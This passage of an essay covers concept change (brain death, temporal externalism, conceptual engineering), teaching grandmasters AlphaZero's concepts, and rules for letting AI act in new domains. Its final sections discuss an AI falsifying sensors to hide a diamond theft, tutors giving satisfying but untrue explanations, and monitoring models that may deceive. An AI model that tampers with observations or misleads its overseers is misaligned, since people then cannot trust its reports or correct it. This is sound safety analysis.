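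A concept can split without producing separate words. *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages* (Brandom, 2007) discusses the word "weight", drawing on the philosopher Mark Wilson's work. People sometimes use the word for mass and sometimes for the pull of gravity. Neither use explains why they call astronauts in orbit weightless, since the astronauts keep their mass and the Earth still pulls on them strongly. Wilson compares such a concept to an atlas with several maps of the same terrain, each drawn by a different method and useful for a different task. People can keep the one word as long as they know which map they are using. A reporter would also have to know which map a person is using, or it could give them an answer that is true only on another map.

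### Deciding a case

Sometimes people know the relevant facts, but the old use of a word still permits either answer to a question. For most of history, a person who permanently lost either heartbeat and breathing or all brain function soon lost the other too, so nobody had to say which loss amounted to death. Mechanical ventilators separated the two because they could keep oxygen flowing to a beating heart in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working.

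In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat this condition, which it called irreversible coma, as a new criterion for death. The patient had to show no response to stimulation, no movement or breathing, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would support the diagnosis, and doctors were to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. The committee gave practical reasons. Such patients burdened their families and hospitals, and an obsolete definition of death could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

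Doctors had learned a great deal about the condition, but no experiment had shown them that these patients were dead. The committee's proposal depended partly on what people wanted the concept for, as Miles would expect. It was not arbitrary, though, because the old use of "dead" ruled out many proposals, such as counting everyone in a deep sleep as dead, and the facts about recovery ruled out others.

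The decision settled most cases but not all. A 1981 model law for American states counts a person as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain". New Jersey later made an exception for people whose religious beliefs reject the brain criterion. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead by that criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law treated her as alive until her heart stopped in 2018. Her two death certificates are dated more than four years apart.

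The wording of the model law also caused trouble. In some patients who pass all the usual tests for brain death, part of the brain still releases a hormone that controls the body's water balance, and doctors and lawyers dispute whether this counts as one of "all functions". The commission responsible for the law tried to revise it but paused in 2023 after failing to agree. Waismann would have expected something like this, because some open texture can remain after people extend a term to a new case, as Shapiro and Roberts note.

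### When the order of experience matters

People may also reach different answers because they met the same things in a different order. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, develops a version of Wilson's invented case about islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. All the flying things on the island are birds, all the birds fly, and the islanders call them "aves". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things, and nothing they say favours "bird" over "flying thing" as the meaning of "aves".

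An islander named Edwin then sees aeroplanes for the first time. If they are high in the sky, he calls them aves without hesitation, because they fly. When one lands and he sees that it is a machine, he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first comes across aeroplanes on the ground, he does not call them aves, because they are not living things. When one takes off, he concludes that some things that fly are not aves. Either way, Edwin thinks he has corrected a false belief and that his word has kept its meaning. It does not occur to him that he could have made the opposite decision about whether aeroplanes are aves.

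Jackman also describes a real case. In about 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a type of zebra from Kenya, and a few years later they gave the name "Chapman's zebra" to a different-looking type from what is now Zimbabwe. They later found that the two types interbred near the Zambezi river, where one gradually shaded into the other. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi before travelling further south, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species.

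The order can still matter long after people have all the facts. Brandom describes Wilson's account of hardness, which people measure by scratching brittle materials and squeezing soft ones. A material with intermediate properties can test as harder or less hard than another, depending on whether the tester started with the methods for brittle materials or those for soft ones. There may be no fact about which sample is harder. Wilson thinks such situations are normal. In a passage that Milkov (2010) quotes, he calls much of a language's potential use "currently formless", because nobody has yet settled how its words apply in places people rarely visit.

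Staged learning deliberately brings people to such situations. Suppose two teams study machines that assist human memory. One team starts with patients who still recall things mostly with their own neurons, and comes to regard assisted recall as a kind of remembering. The other starts with machines that supply answers their users never learned, and comes to regard whatever a machine supplies as something other than remembering. Eventually both teams study every type of machine and can predict the machines' behavior equally well. They still disagree about whether Bob, who relies equally on his neurons and a machine to recall that Paris is the capital of France, remembers it.

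### The answer as something already there

The philosopher Timothy Williamson would say that one of the teams is wrong, at least if they still mean the same thing by "remember". In *Vagueness* (1994), he argued that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, a person who removes grains from a heap one at a time will at some point remove the grain that makes it no longer a heap, but cannot know which grain that was.

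Williamson defends this hard-to-believe claim with an argument from ordinary logic. Suppose that "This is a heap" is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, this is not a heap. Since it is not false, it is not the case that this is not a heap. These conclusions contradict each other, so the sentence must be either true or false. Defenders of truth-value gaps have to reject one of the steps, and many do, for instance by denying that whenever a sentence is not true, things are not as it describes.

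Williamson also explains why people cannot find the boundary. Its position depends on how all speakers of the language use the word, and would have been slightly different if they had used it slightly differently. Someone who named the right grain could therefore easily have been wrong, so their belief would be right by luck and would not count as knowledge.

If this account is correct, people can be wrong about an answer they have learned to give. Two teams that disagree about the same question cannot both be right, however well they have studied. But what a team's words mean depends partly on how the team uses them. After years of separate work, "remember" may have a slightly different boundary in each team's language, and then both teams could be right because they would be answering different questions. Learning would help mainly by changing how people speak until Bob's case was no longer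 near a boundary, and it would not have shown them where the old boundary was.

The account also weakens one argument for having people learn first. If the old question had an answer, an AI that knew human speech in much more detail might conceivably work it out, though people couldn't check the result. This seems most plausible for heaps, where people tend to use the word at one end of a scale and not at the other. It is much less plausible for Edwin's aves, because Jackman stipulates that the islanders' beliefs support both meanings equally, and it is hard to see what else could have favoured one before they saw an aeroplane.

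Other philosophers think nature sets the boundary. Shapiro and Roberts describe a widely held view, going back to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, that words such as "gold" are meant to pick out a kind with its own underlying structure. When scientists discover that structure, they can correct mistakes in how people apply the word. Neuroscientists might similarly discover a natural division between remembering and being told. If they did, one team's answer would be wrong for a reason that both teams could come to understand.

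This would be the best result for staged learning, but there may be several natural divisions. Shapiro and Roberts point out that how people classify things depends on their purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, whereas a biologist groups them with oranges. They say that scientific purposes are important but are not the only ones that determine how words apply.

### Later use as part of earlier meaning

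Jackman's solution, temporal externalism, is that what a person means by a word can depend partly on how people later use it. If Edwin first sees aeroplanes in the sky, then "ave" already meant "flying thing" when he was a child.

The argument builds on views that many philosophers already accept. Kripke held that a speaker can refer to the ancient philosopher Thales because a chain of past uses connects the name to him. Tyler Burge held that what a person means by "contract" depends partly on how others in their community use the word. A speaker therefore relies on a practice that includes other people and extends into the past. Jackman sees no good reason for the practice to end at the moment of speaking, especially since people readily interpret their predecessors in light of later discoveries.

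Jackman answers the objection that the future cannot affect the past by saying that no backward causation is involved. Later events can make a description of an earlier event correct without causing anything in it. Someone whose lottery number comes up five days after they bought the ticket did buy the winning ticket, even though the draw did not affect the purchase.

Jackman also limits which later developments count. When people find a conflict among the things they say with a word, they can resolve it by giving up some beliefs and keeping others. A resolution is accessible if it preserves enough of the most entrenched beliefs and applications, and no rival preserves significantly more. "Bird" and "flying thing" were both accessible meanings for "ave". English speakers once used "girl" for children of both sexes, but the present use was not accessible from the old one, so the word changed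 its meaning. Jackman admits that this sketch is "a little impressionistic".

On this view, an unsettled meaning differs from an indeterminate one. The meaning of "ave" is unsettled before the aeroplanes arrive, because later events could still settle it either way, but afterwards people can look back and say that it had a determinate meaning. If the islanders had died out before they saw an aeroplane, the meaning of "ave" would have been permanently indeterminate. If a speaker mistakes twins for one person and uses one name for both, the name is indeterminate in a different way, because the indeterminacy comes from the speaker's confusion and no later use will resolve it.

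For example, Grant's zebras in Kenya have striped feet, but those in Zimbabwe do not. Imagine that an honest AI heard someone say in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet. Even if it knew everything about the animals, it could not have said whether this was true unless it could also foresee where the naturalists would travel. It could have agreed straight away that Grant's zebra has stripes, because this was true on either meaning.

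On Jackman's account, people who learn a domain can get the facts wrong, and they can also drift to a use that was never accessible and mistake it for the old one. But as long as they remain one community, they cannot be wrong in choosing between accessible meanings. If a community splits and each part settles on a different accessible meaning, Jackman accepts that the original word had no determinate meaning. The two memory teams could therefore learn equally well and disagree, in which case their original question had no determinate answer. If only one team had existed, its answer would have been right all along. Jackman finds this consequence tolerable because it fits ordinary intuitions about split communities, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to know today which questions an AI can answer.

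In a later paper, *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman restricts the view to changes people make for epistemic rather than pragmatic reasons. The Harvard committee wanted to ease the burden on hospitals and avoid disputes over organs, so its decision probably would not count as revealing what "dead" had always meant.

The view remains controversial. *Meaning in time* argues that meanings have histories but not futures. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) is more sympathetic and finds reason to expect that the view can be true of some natural-kind words. Wilson drew a different conclusion from the islanders than Jackman did. He held that evidence for what a word applies to should come from what people say at the time, and suggested that "ave" partially referred to both birds and flying things, the kind of account Field had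 given of "mass". Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer either treatment.

### A new concept in place of the old one

Both of these accounts assume that people are still answering their original question, but they may instead have replaced it. Advocates of conceptual engineering, the project of assessing and improving concepts, often accept that the improved concept is a different one. Rudolf Carnap had recommended a similar practice, explication, in which a philosopher replaces an inexact concept with a more precise and fruitful one. The Harvard committee's proposal fits this description well.

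In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that Carnap's method changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Hearing about a tidier concept with the same name doesn't answer someone who asks what knowledge is. In staged learning, changing the subject could be dangerous as well as frustrating. Suppose that people studying mirror-image biology redefine a healthy animal as one whose organs all work normally. The answer to "Will my dog be healthy?" is now clearly yes, so the robot surgeon goes ahead, and the dog starves just as it would have before the redefinition.

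Herman Cappelen, a leading defender of conceptual engineering, replies that people can stay on the same topic even when a word comes to apply to different things. Two people who speak of "mothers" in different decades can be talking about the same topic even though the later speaker applies the word to more women. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, argues that this reply works if the objection rests on ordinary judgements about whether people are saying the same thing, but fails against another version of the objection.

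Another reply is that a revised concept might count as a continuation of the old one if it still serves the same purposes. "Dead", for example, helps people decide when to stop treatment, when to mourn and when an heir may inherit. This test helps with the dog, since people want to know whether an animal is healthy partly because they want it to live, and the revised concept would no longer give them that information. But a concept can have several purposes, and different definitions may serve different ones. If one definition of death suited surgeons and another suited mourners, we could not use the test to decide which definition continued the old concept.

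Belleri (2021) finds both of these replies inadequate. She proposes that people can begin either a semantically conservative inquiry, in which they do not permit the meanings of their words to change, or a semantically progressive one, in which they do. Belleri thinks this distinction greatly weakens Strawson's objection, since a change of meaning breaks the rules of a conservative inquiry, but people who agreed to a progressive inquiry have no reason to object to one.

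Staged learning is meant for questions that the present meanings of words cannot settle, so it has to be progressive about some questions, but not about all of them. Before studying memory machines, people could agree that "remember" may change its meaning but that "Is Bob in pain?" must keep its present one. They could also write down what they wanted to know when they asked whether Bob remembers, so that they would notice if a later definition left it out.

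Temporal externalists can reply differently. In *Construction and continuity*, Jackman connects their view with the possibility of conceptual engineering without conceptual change. On their view, if an improved use was accessible from the old one, the engineers have only settled what people already meant. This reply would not work for the redefinition of "healthy", assuming that people's belief that a healthy animal can eat and stay alive is as entrenched as any they have about health. *The Old Problem Problem* argues that after sixty years none of the replies to Strawson is fully adequate, and that a deeper problem would remain even if engineers did not change the subject.

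If people do replace their concepts, they cannot easily be wrong about whether the new one applies to a case they designed it to cover, though they can still be wrong to adopt it, because it may serve their purposes badly or hide something they care about. The two memory teams could then learn equally well and give different answers about Bob without contradicting each other, because they would be answering different questions.

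The teams could find out how much of their disagreement matters by describing each case without the word. If a court wants to know whether Bob's testimony comes from something he saw, the teams can trace the machine's part in his answer and agree on the result. If a school wants to know whether Bob would give the same answer with the machine switched off, they can test it. But if the school also wants to know whether he deserves a mark for knowing the capital of France, the teams may have no more facts to discover, and somebody will have to choose how to use the word. An AI that marked examinations before then would have to adopt one team's use, and its pupils would grow up with it.

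## Teaching people concepts that machines have formed

When people start to study a new domain, an AI system may already predict events there better than they can. Its success may come partly from machine-only concepts, which the system uses and people do not yet have. If people could learn these concepts from the machine instead of rediscovering them, the learning step of staged learning could go much faster.

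Chess offers the most carefully measured example. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its neural network. But a strong program may also represent the game in ways that people don't. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

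Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and chess players lack, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

### Finding a concept nobody has named

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, the concept vector *v*. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply each activation by the matching entry of *v* and add up the results. This method assumes that the network stores concepts in a simple, linear way. They call the assumption strong but note that it has worked for many other networks, and they accept that it will miss any concept stored differently.

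The usual way to find such a vector is to label positions that show the concept, which is impossible if nobody knows what the concept is. The researchers used AlphaZero's own choices instead. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and picks the line of play it rates best. If it picked that line for a reason, the reason should be more visible in the activations along the chosen line than along a line it rejected. So they look for a vector that satisfies

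minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t* up to *T*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, *z*ₜ⁻ is the corresponding list for the rejected line, and *T* is the length of the lines. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in *v*. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the difference has to exceed some margin.)

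Suppose a network had only three activations. In one position they are (2, 5, 1) for the chosen line and (1, 3, 4) for the rejected line. The chosen line might be better because it has more of the first or second activation, or less of the third. In another position the activations are (1, 4, 6) for the chosen line and (3, 2, 5) for the rejected one. Only the second activation differs in the same direction both times, so the simplest vector that fits is (0, 1, 0). One layer of the real network has 16,384 activations, so a single comparison leaves a huge number of possibilities open. The researchers therefore compare each chosen line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves.

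For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because it may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

### Choosing which concepts to teach

This procedure produces many vectors. Some represent ideas that every chess player knows, and others fit only one position. The researchers first looked where new ideas seemed likely. They took two versions of AlphaZero whose Elo ratings differed by 75 points, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions in which the two versions preferred different moves, since any difference between them came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

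They also compared how varied the network's activations were for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and for positions from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The boards were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, so the difference probably came from how the network represented them. This evidence is indirect, because it shows human games only as AlphaZero's network represents them.

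The researchers next tested whether another AI could learn each concept. For each vector, they collected example positions, which they call prototypes, in which the vector distinguished AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that had already learned chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained it to match the final version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Requiring a suitable student eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

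Students learned the surviving concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the students who studied one concept also improved more on random positions than the students who trained on them, so the examples may have taught something about strong play in general as well as the particular concept.

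A concept can be teachable and still be familiar to people, so the researchers added a test of novelty. They extracted the main directions along which activations vary in human games, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions:

novelty = error using the human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. So out of 1,000 initial candidates, 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

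The score can't show that no player has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues point out that almost any complex chess concept is related to known ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage, and that any description in existing words will make it sound familiar. They chose a numerical measure partly to avoid arguing about this.

### What an example looks like

In one position from the study, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

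The visible difference between a grandmaster's plan and AlphaZero's can be small. In a position from another concept, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The only difference is that Black's pawn has moved, which exposes the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. This exchange leaves White better, but White would be lost if the black pawn were still on its original square.

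Another example of the same concept begins with a quiet queen move and leads to the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that a reader may not see what the two positions have in common. They also graphed how the concept relates to ones people have already named. The concept is positively linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which fits the positions, but knowing this would hardly allow anyone to find the moves.

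### Four grandmasters, before and after

All four players in the study had held a world championship title of some kind, and at least one held one at the time. Each player studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or gave them any explanation in words. Chess teachers often use themed puzzles in a similar way, though they usually name the theme.

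The players worked at home, according to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues. They had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. They also wrote down their thinking, and the researchers counted a correct move as wrong if the reasoning was wrong, which made it harder to score by guessing.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
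|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's play and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. This is a large improvement for lifelong players to make in an hour of study, and their comments suggest that the ideas were unfamiliar. One player called a plan useful but "not natural", and another idea was described as "very nice" but "hard to spot" even with the solution in view.

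The statistical evidence is weaker than reported. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But if the concepts are independent, 13 whole-number changes with 8 rises, 2 falls and that average must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain would still be larger than chance would usually produce.

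A larger uncertainty is what the players learned. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply expect the answer to be a strange move and look harder for one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level search for unobvious ideas all the time. They also note that some puzzles may have been harder than others. They assigned puzzles to phases at random, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, chance could easily have made one set harder.

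A control group would have helped show whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned to choose moves a little more like AlphaZero's in general. Other grandmasters could have spent the hour on AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about different concepts and then taken the same final test. If they had improved as much, that would have pointed to general learning. The researchers ran almost exactly this comparison on their student networks, but world champions are harder to recruit. They fairly describe the human study as a proof of concept. It shows that very strong players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after a short look at its play, and makes it plausible that they picked up particular concepts.

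### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides much more data, though without a controlled lesson. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played move 37, which it estimated a human would choose with a probability of 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The DeepMind researcher David Silver explains why the move was surprising in an interview in *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection by Dharna, Lu and colleagues. Players learn early on to make this type of move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Silver adds that players now consider it reasonable. Professionals also study the corner patterns that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, developed in place of traditional ones.

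Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the effect of superhuman Go programs on professional play. For more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021, they used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves with no earlier record in the same situation, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

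*Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, describes work by Choi and colleagues showing that the quality of moves stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. AlphaGo had played Lee the year before the program's release, so seeing a machine's brilliant moves apparently helped players less than being able to try positions on a machine of their own. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

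The review also describes a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to such programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, but it can't show whether the players with access understood the new moves or memorised them.

Copying would explain much of the change in how people play Go. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when researchers replayed 300 years of human games, a program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as the human much more often in games from 2017 onwards. One hypothesis is that people copy the machine's solutions and pass them on. The novelty that Shin and colleagues found is compatible with this, because a move copied from a program counts as new the first time a human plays it. But they also tested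 whether memorisation could account for the gains, and found that moves that differed from the program's choice had improved too. Players can't have copied those moves directly from that program, although they may have copied them from another.

Players can also adopt a move without having the concept behind it. Silver says that move 37 is now part of Go knowledge, yet Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) say in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that whatever general concept motivated it is still not understood. Both may be right. Someone can know that a move on the fifth line is sometimes good and still be unable to say when. This matters little if they are copying a familiar opening, but it matters a lot if the opponent does something new. Staged learning needs people who can handle the new case, and the readiness test is meant to check whether they can.

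### New words for machine concepts

Chess players use words such as "fork" and "pin" to discuss each other's games without describing every piece on the board. The concepts from AlphaZero have no such names. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need neologisms, new words for machine concepts that people should learn or human concepts that machines should learn.

They argue that a good word has to be at a useful level of abstraction. A complete account of the calculations inside a network is too detailed for anyone to use. The summary "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for position" is easy to remember, but too general to predict a move. A word that survives in ordinary language is usually somewhere in between, and people can combine it with other words, as with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

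New words also guard against a common mistake in research on neural networks, which is to assume that a network's concept matches the human concept it is named after. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Calling it sentiment_M, with M for machine, would remind people that the network's concept probably differs from theirs in ways they have yet to discover. New words are useful in staged learning for the same reason, since a familiar word can hide the fact that the question has changed. If an AI's concept of remembering is called "remember_M", nobody will mistake the answer to "Does Bob remember_M the capital of France?" for an answer to the original question.

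As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added words to a language model by training only the numbers that represent each new word, using pairs of better and worse responses as training data. One word made the model control the length of its responses, and another made the responses more varied. Both taught the model something people already understood. A third word, good_M, stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and people could use it in a prompt to learn what kinds of responses the model rated highly.

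One objection is that people can already describe any concept with enough existing words. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible, but ask how anyone would talk about houses if they had to describe one every time. Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself, since models have become steadily better at using human concepts as they have grown. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this held while machines were catching up with people, and that machines that surpass people will probably widen the gap again. The chess and Go programs support this reply, but only for narrow systems that learned with little or no human data. A language model learns most of its concepts from what people write, so its concepts may stay closer to human ones.

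People can also have a word for something without understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks just beyond what they can do alone but achievable with help. If the grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero, it was because they were already close to understanding its concepts. A beginner could learn names for the same concepts and still not understand them, and some machine concepts may be out of reach for everyone.

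### Teaching in conversation

The grandmasters could see what AlphaZero would play but could not ask it why their own move was worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds, and the effect of free programs on Go suggests that this would help. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that a language model should teach people about itself in conversation. The model would keep track of what the person knows and has misunderstood, and offer explanations before the person thinks to ask.

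They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37". It then sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, explains the idea in small steps and answers questions. A good human coach teaches in much the same way, but a coach has to understand the concept first, and no human understands this one.

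The tutor would also have to explain its concept truthfully, which raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. A tutor trained to give explanations that students find helpful could learn to give satisfying ones that have little to do with why it plays as it does. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their players lines of play without explanations. Kim and colleagues rely on the model to cooperate, and say that conversation is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may deceive, because it can miss important behaviour. For such cases they suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal workings, and comparing its answers with the effects of the alteration. This would make deception harder, because the model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it does not control, but it depends on researchers being able to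 interpret that evidence.

Such teaching is hard to test because each conversation depends on what the learner says. No two learners get the same lesson, so researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or isolate what affected the result. Another language model could play the learner in early trials, much as an earlier version of AlphaZero did in the chess study, but people may still be unable to learn a concept that one network can teach another.

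Tailored lessons may also leave people with different concepts, which is a problem because staged learning requires shared ones. Kim and colleagues consider the objection that a conversation leaves nothing that others can inspect and agree on. They answer that the model could write a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, for people to check and improve. A report would help two learners notice that they had come away with different ideas, but they would still need another way to decide which to keep.

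### What a fixed goal makes easy

Chess players can test AlphaZero's judgments without trusting its explanations or opinions. A player who doubts the bishop move can play it in a hundred games and count the wins. Go moves can be tested the same way. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared nearly a million moves by professionals with the choices of a program that had trained itself. The average gap between the human's move and the program's was 3.43 for players who won their games and 3.88 for players who lost. The difference is small for any single move, but it shows that the program's standard agrees with an independent measure, who wins the game.

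The method for finding concepts also depends on this. Schut and colleagues measured learning in both the student networks and the grandmasters by agreement with AlphaZero, which is a sensible measure of chess knowledge because AlphaZero wins. The grandmasters' agreement rose from 25% to 47%, so they had almost certainly become better at those positions.

None of this settled a question that had been indeterminate, which is the kind that matters for staged learning. The rules of chess determined what counted as a win before AlphaZero existed, so whether the bishop belongs on g5 was a hard question that already had a determinate answer. Chess does have a few indeterminate questions, such as whether giving up the queen is really a sacrifice if it leaves White with the better position. AlphaZero's games can show exactly what White gets in return, but players still have to decide what they want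 the word "sacrifice" to cover.

An AI that manages memory machines might have a concept that predicts which patients will still recall a fact after doctors switch the machine off. Doctors could learn it as the grandmasters did, by studying example patients and then making predictions about new ones, scored against the patients' later recall. This would be valuable, and it might supply the distinction people need to split the old question into clearer ones. But the AI might also sort patients into those who remember and those who do not, and after lessons the doctors might agree with it about twice as often as before. No later outcome would show whether this sorting was correct. The doctors may have noticed something about memory that they had missed, or they may have learned how the AI uses the word "remember", and their scores would be the same in either case.

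## Deciding that a domain is ready for AI to act in

Before anyone lets an AI act on judgements about memory that doctors have learned from it, they need a test of whether the doctors now understand memory better or have only adopted the AI's way of using the word. They also need a rule for what the AI may do given the result. In the discussion of the ELK report, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed a rule that loosens gradually as people learn.

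### A penalty for unfamiliar states

Under Dalrymple's proposal, the system measures how far each state in the AI's model of the world is from the closest state that people can represent. It penalises distant states, which gives the AI a reason to avoid plans that lead to them. Once people have modelled a region that used to be distant, their informed evaluation of it replaces the penalty.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the AI scores a state by taking the rating people would give to the closest familiar state and multiplying it by exp(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between the two. A familiar state has a distance of 0, so it keeps its full rating. A plan to treat memory loss with implanted machines leads to a state at distance 3, and the closest familiar state is one in which the patients simply recover, which people rate at 100. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the plan scores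 about 5. Ordinary memory training leads to a familiar state that people rate at 20, so it scores 20 and ranks well above the implants.

People then study the machines until their own model contains a state only 0.3 away from the outcome, which raises the weight to about 0.74. If they still rate the outcome at 100, the plan scores 74 and the AI chooses it. But they may have learned that patients with these machines cannot tell supplied memories from their own, and now rate the outcome at 10. The plan then scores about 7, and the AI stays with memory training. The release therefore depends on what people conclude about a domain as well as on how much of it they have studied.

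Multiplication works here only because no rating is negative. If people rated a disaster at −100, a distance of 3 would shrink the rating to about −5, and the AI would treat unfamiliar disasters as mild ones. Setting the worst outcome at zero avoids this. A large enough rating can also outweigh the penalty, since an outcome rated at 1,000 would still score about 50 at distance 3. If no rating can exceed 100 and the AI always has a familiar option worth 20, it will never choose a state at a distance of more than about 1.6, because 100 × exp(−*d*) is less than 20 there. The cap on ratings turns the gradual penalty into a firm boundary, much like the hold in staged learning.

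It is much harder to choose the distance than the weight, because most simple measures would barely penalise the mirror-imaged dog.

### Falsified sensors at distance zero

Paul Christiano objected that a state with falsified sensors can have a distance of zero from an ordinary one. If the system compares states by what people would observe, a vault whose diamond has been stolen and whose video has been doctored matches the ordinary vault exactly. The AI would receive no penalty for the theft, and people would rate the outcome as though the diamond were safe.

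One reply is to compare how the states would respond to a wide range of actions. The two vaults look the same on camera, but they differ as soon as somebody walks in and reaches for the diamond. This catches crude tampering, though an AI that can falsify a camera may be able to falsify whatever else people are likely to check. For checks that nobody carries out, the system has to use the AI's own predictions, and translating those into human terms is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

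Another reply is to limit the distance rule to states that no human description fits. People already understand theft and faked videos, so a theft hidden by a faked video is a familiar state, and zero is the right distance for it. People don't know which of two familiar states the vault is in, and an honest reporter would tell them. This seems the better reply, but it means that the rule is unsafe without an honest reporter. The rule might even make matters worse, because an AI penalized for outcomes that look unfamiliar has a reason to make strange outcomes look ordinary.

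### Feeling ready

Even with an honest reporter, somebody has to check that people have modelled the new region. The easiest way is to ask them, but people are poor judges of how well they understand things.

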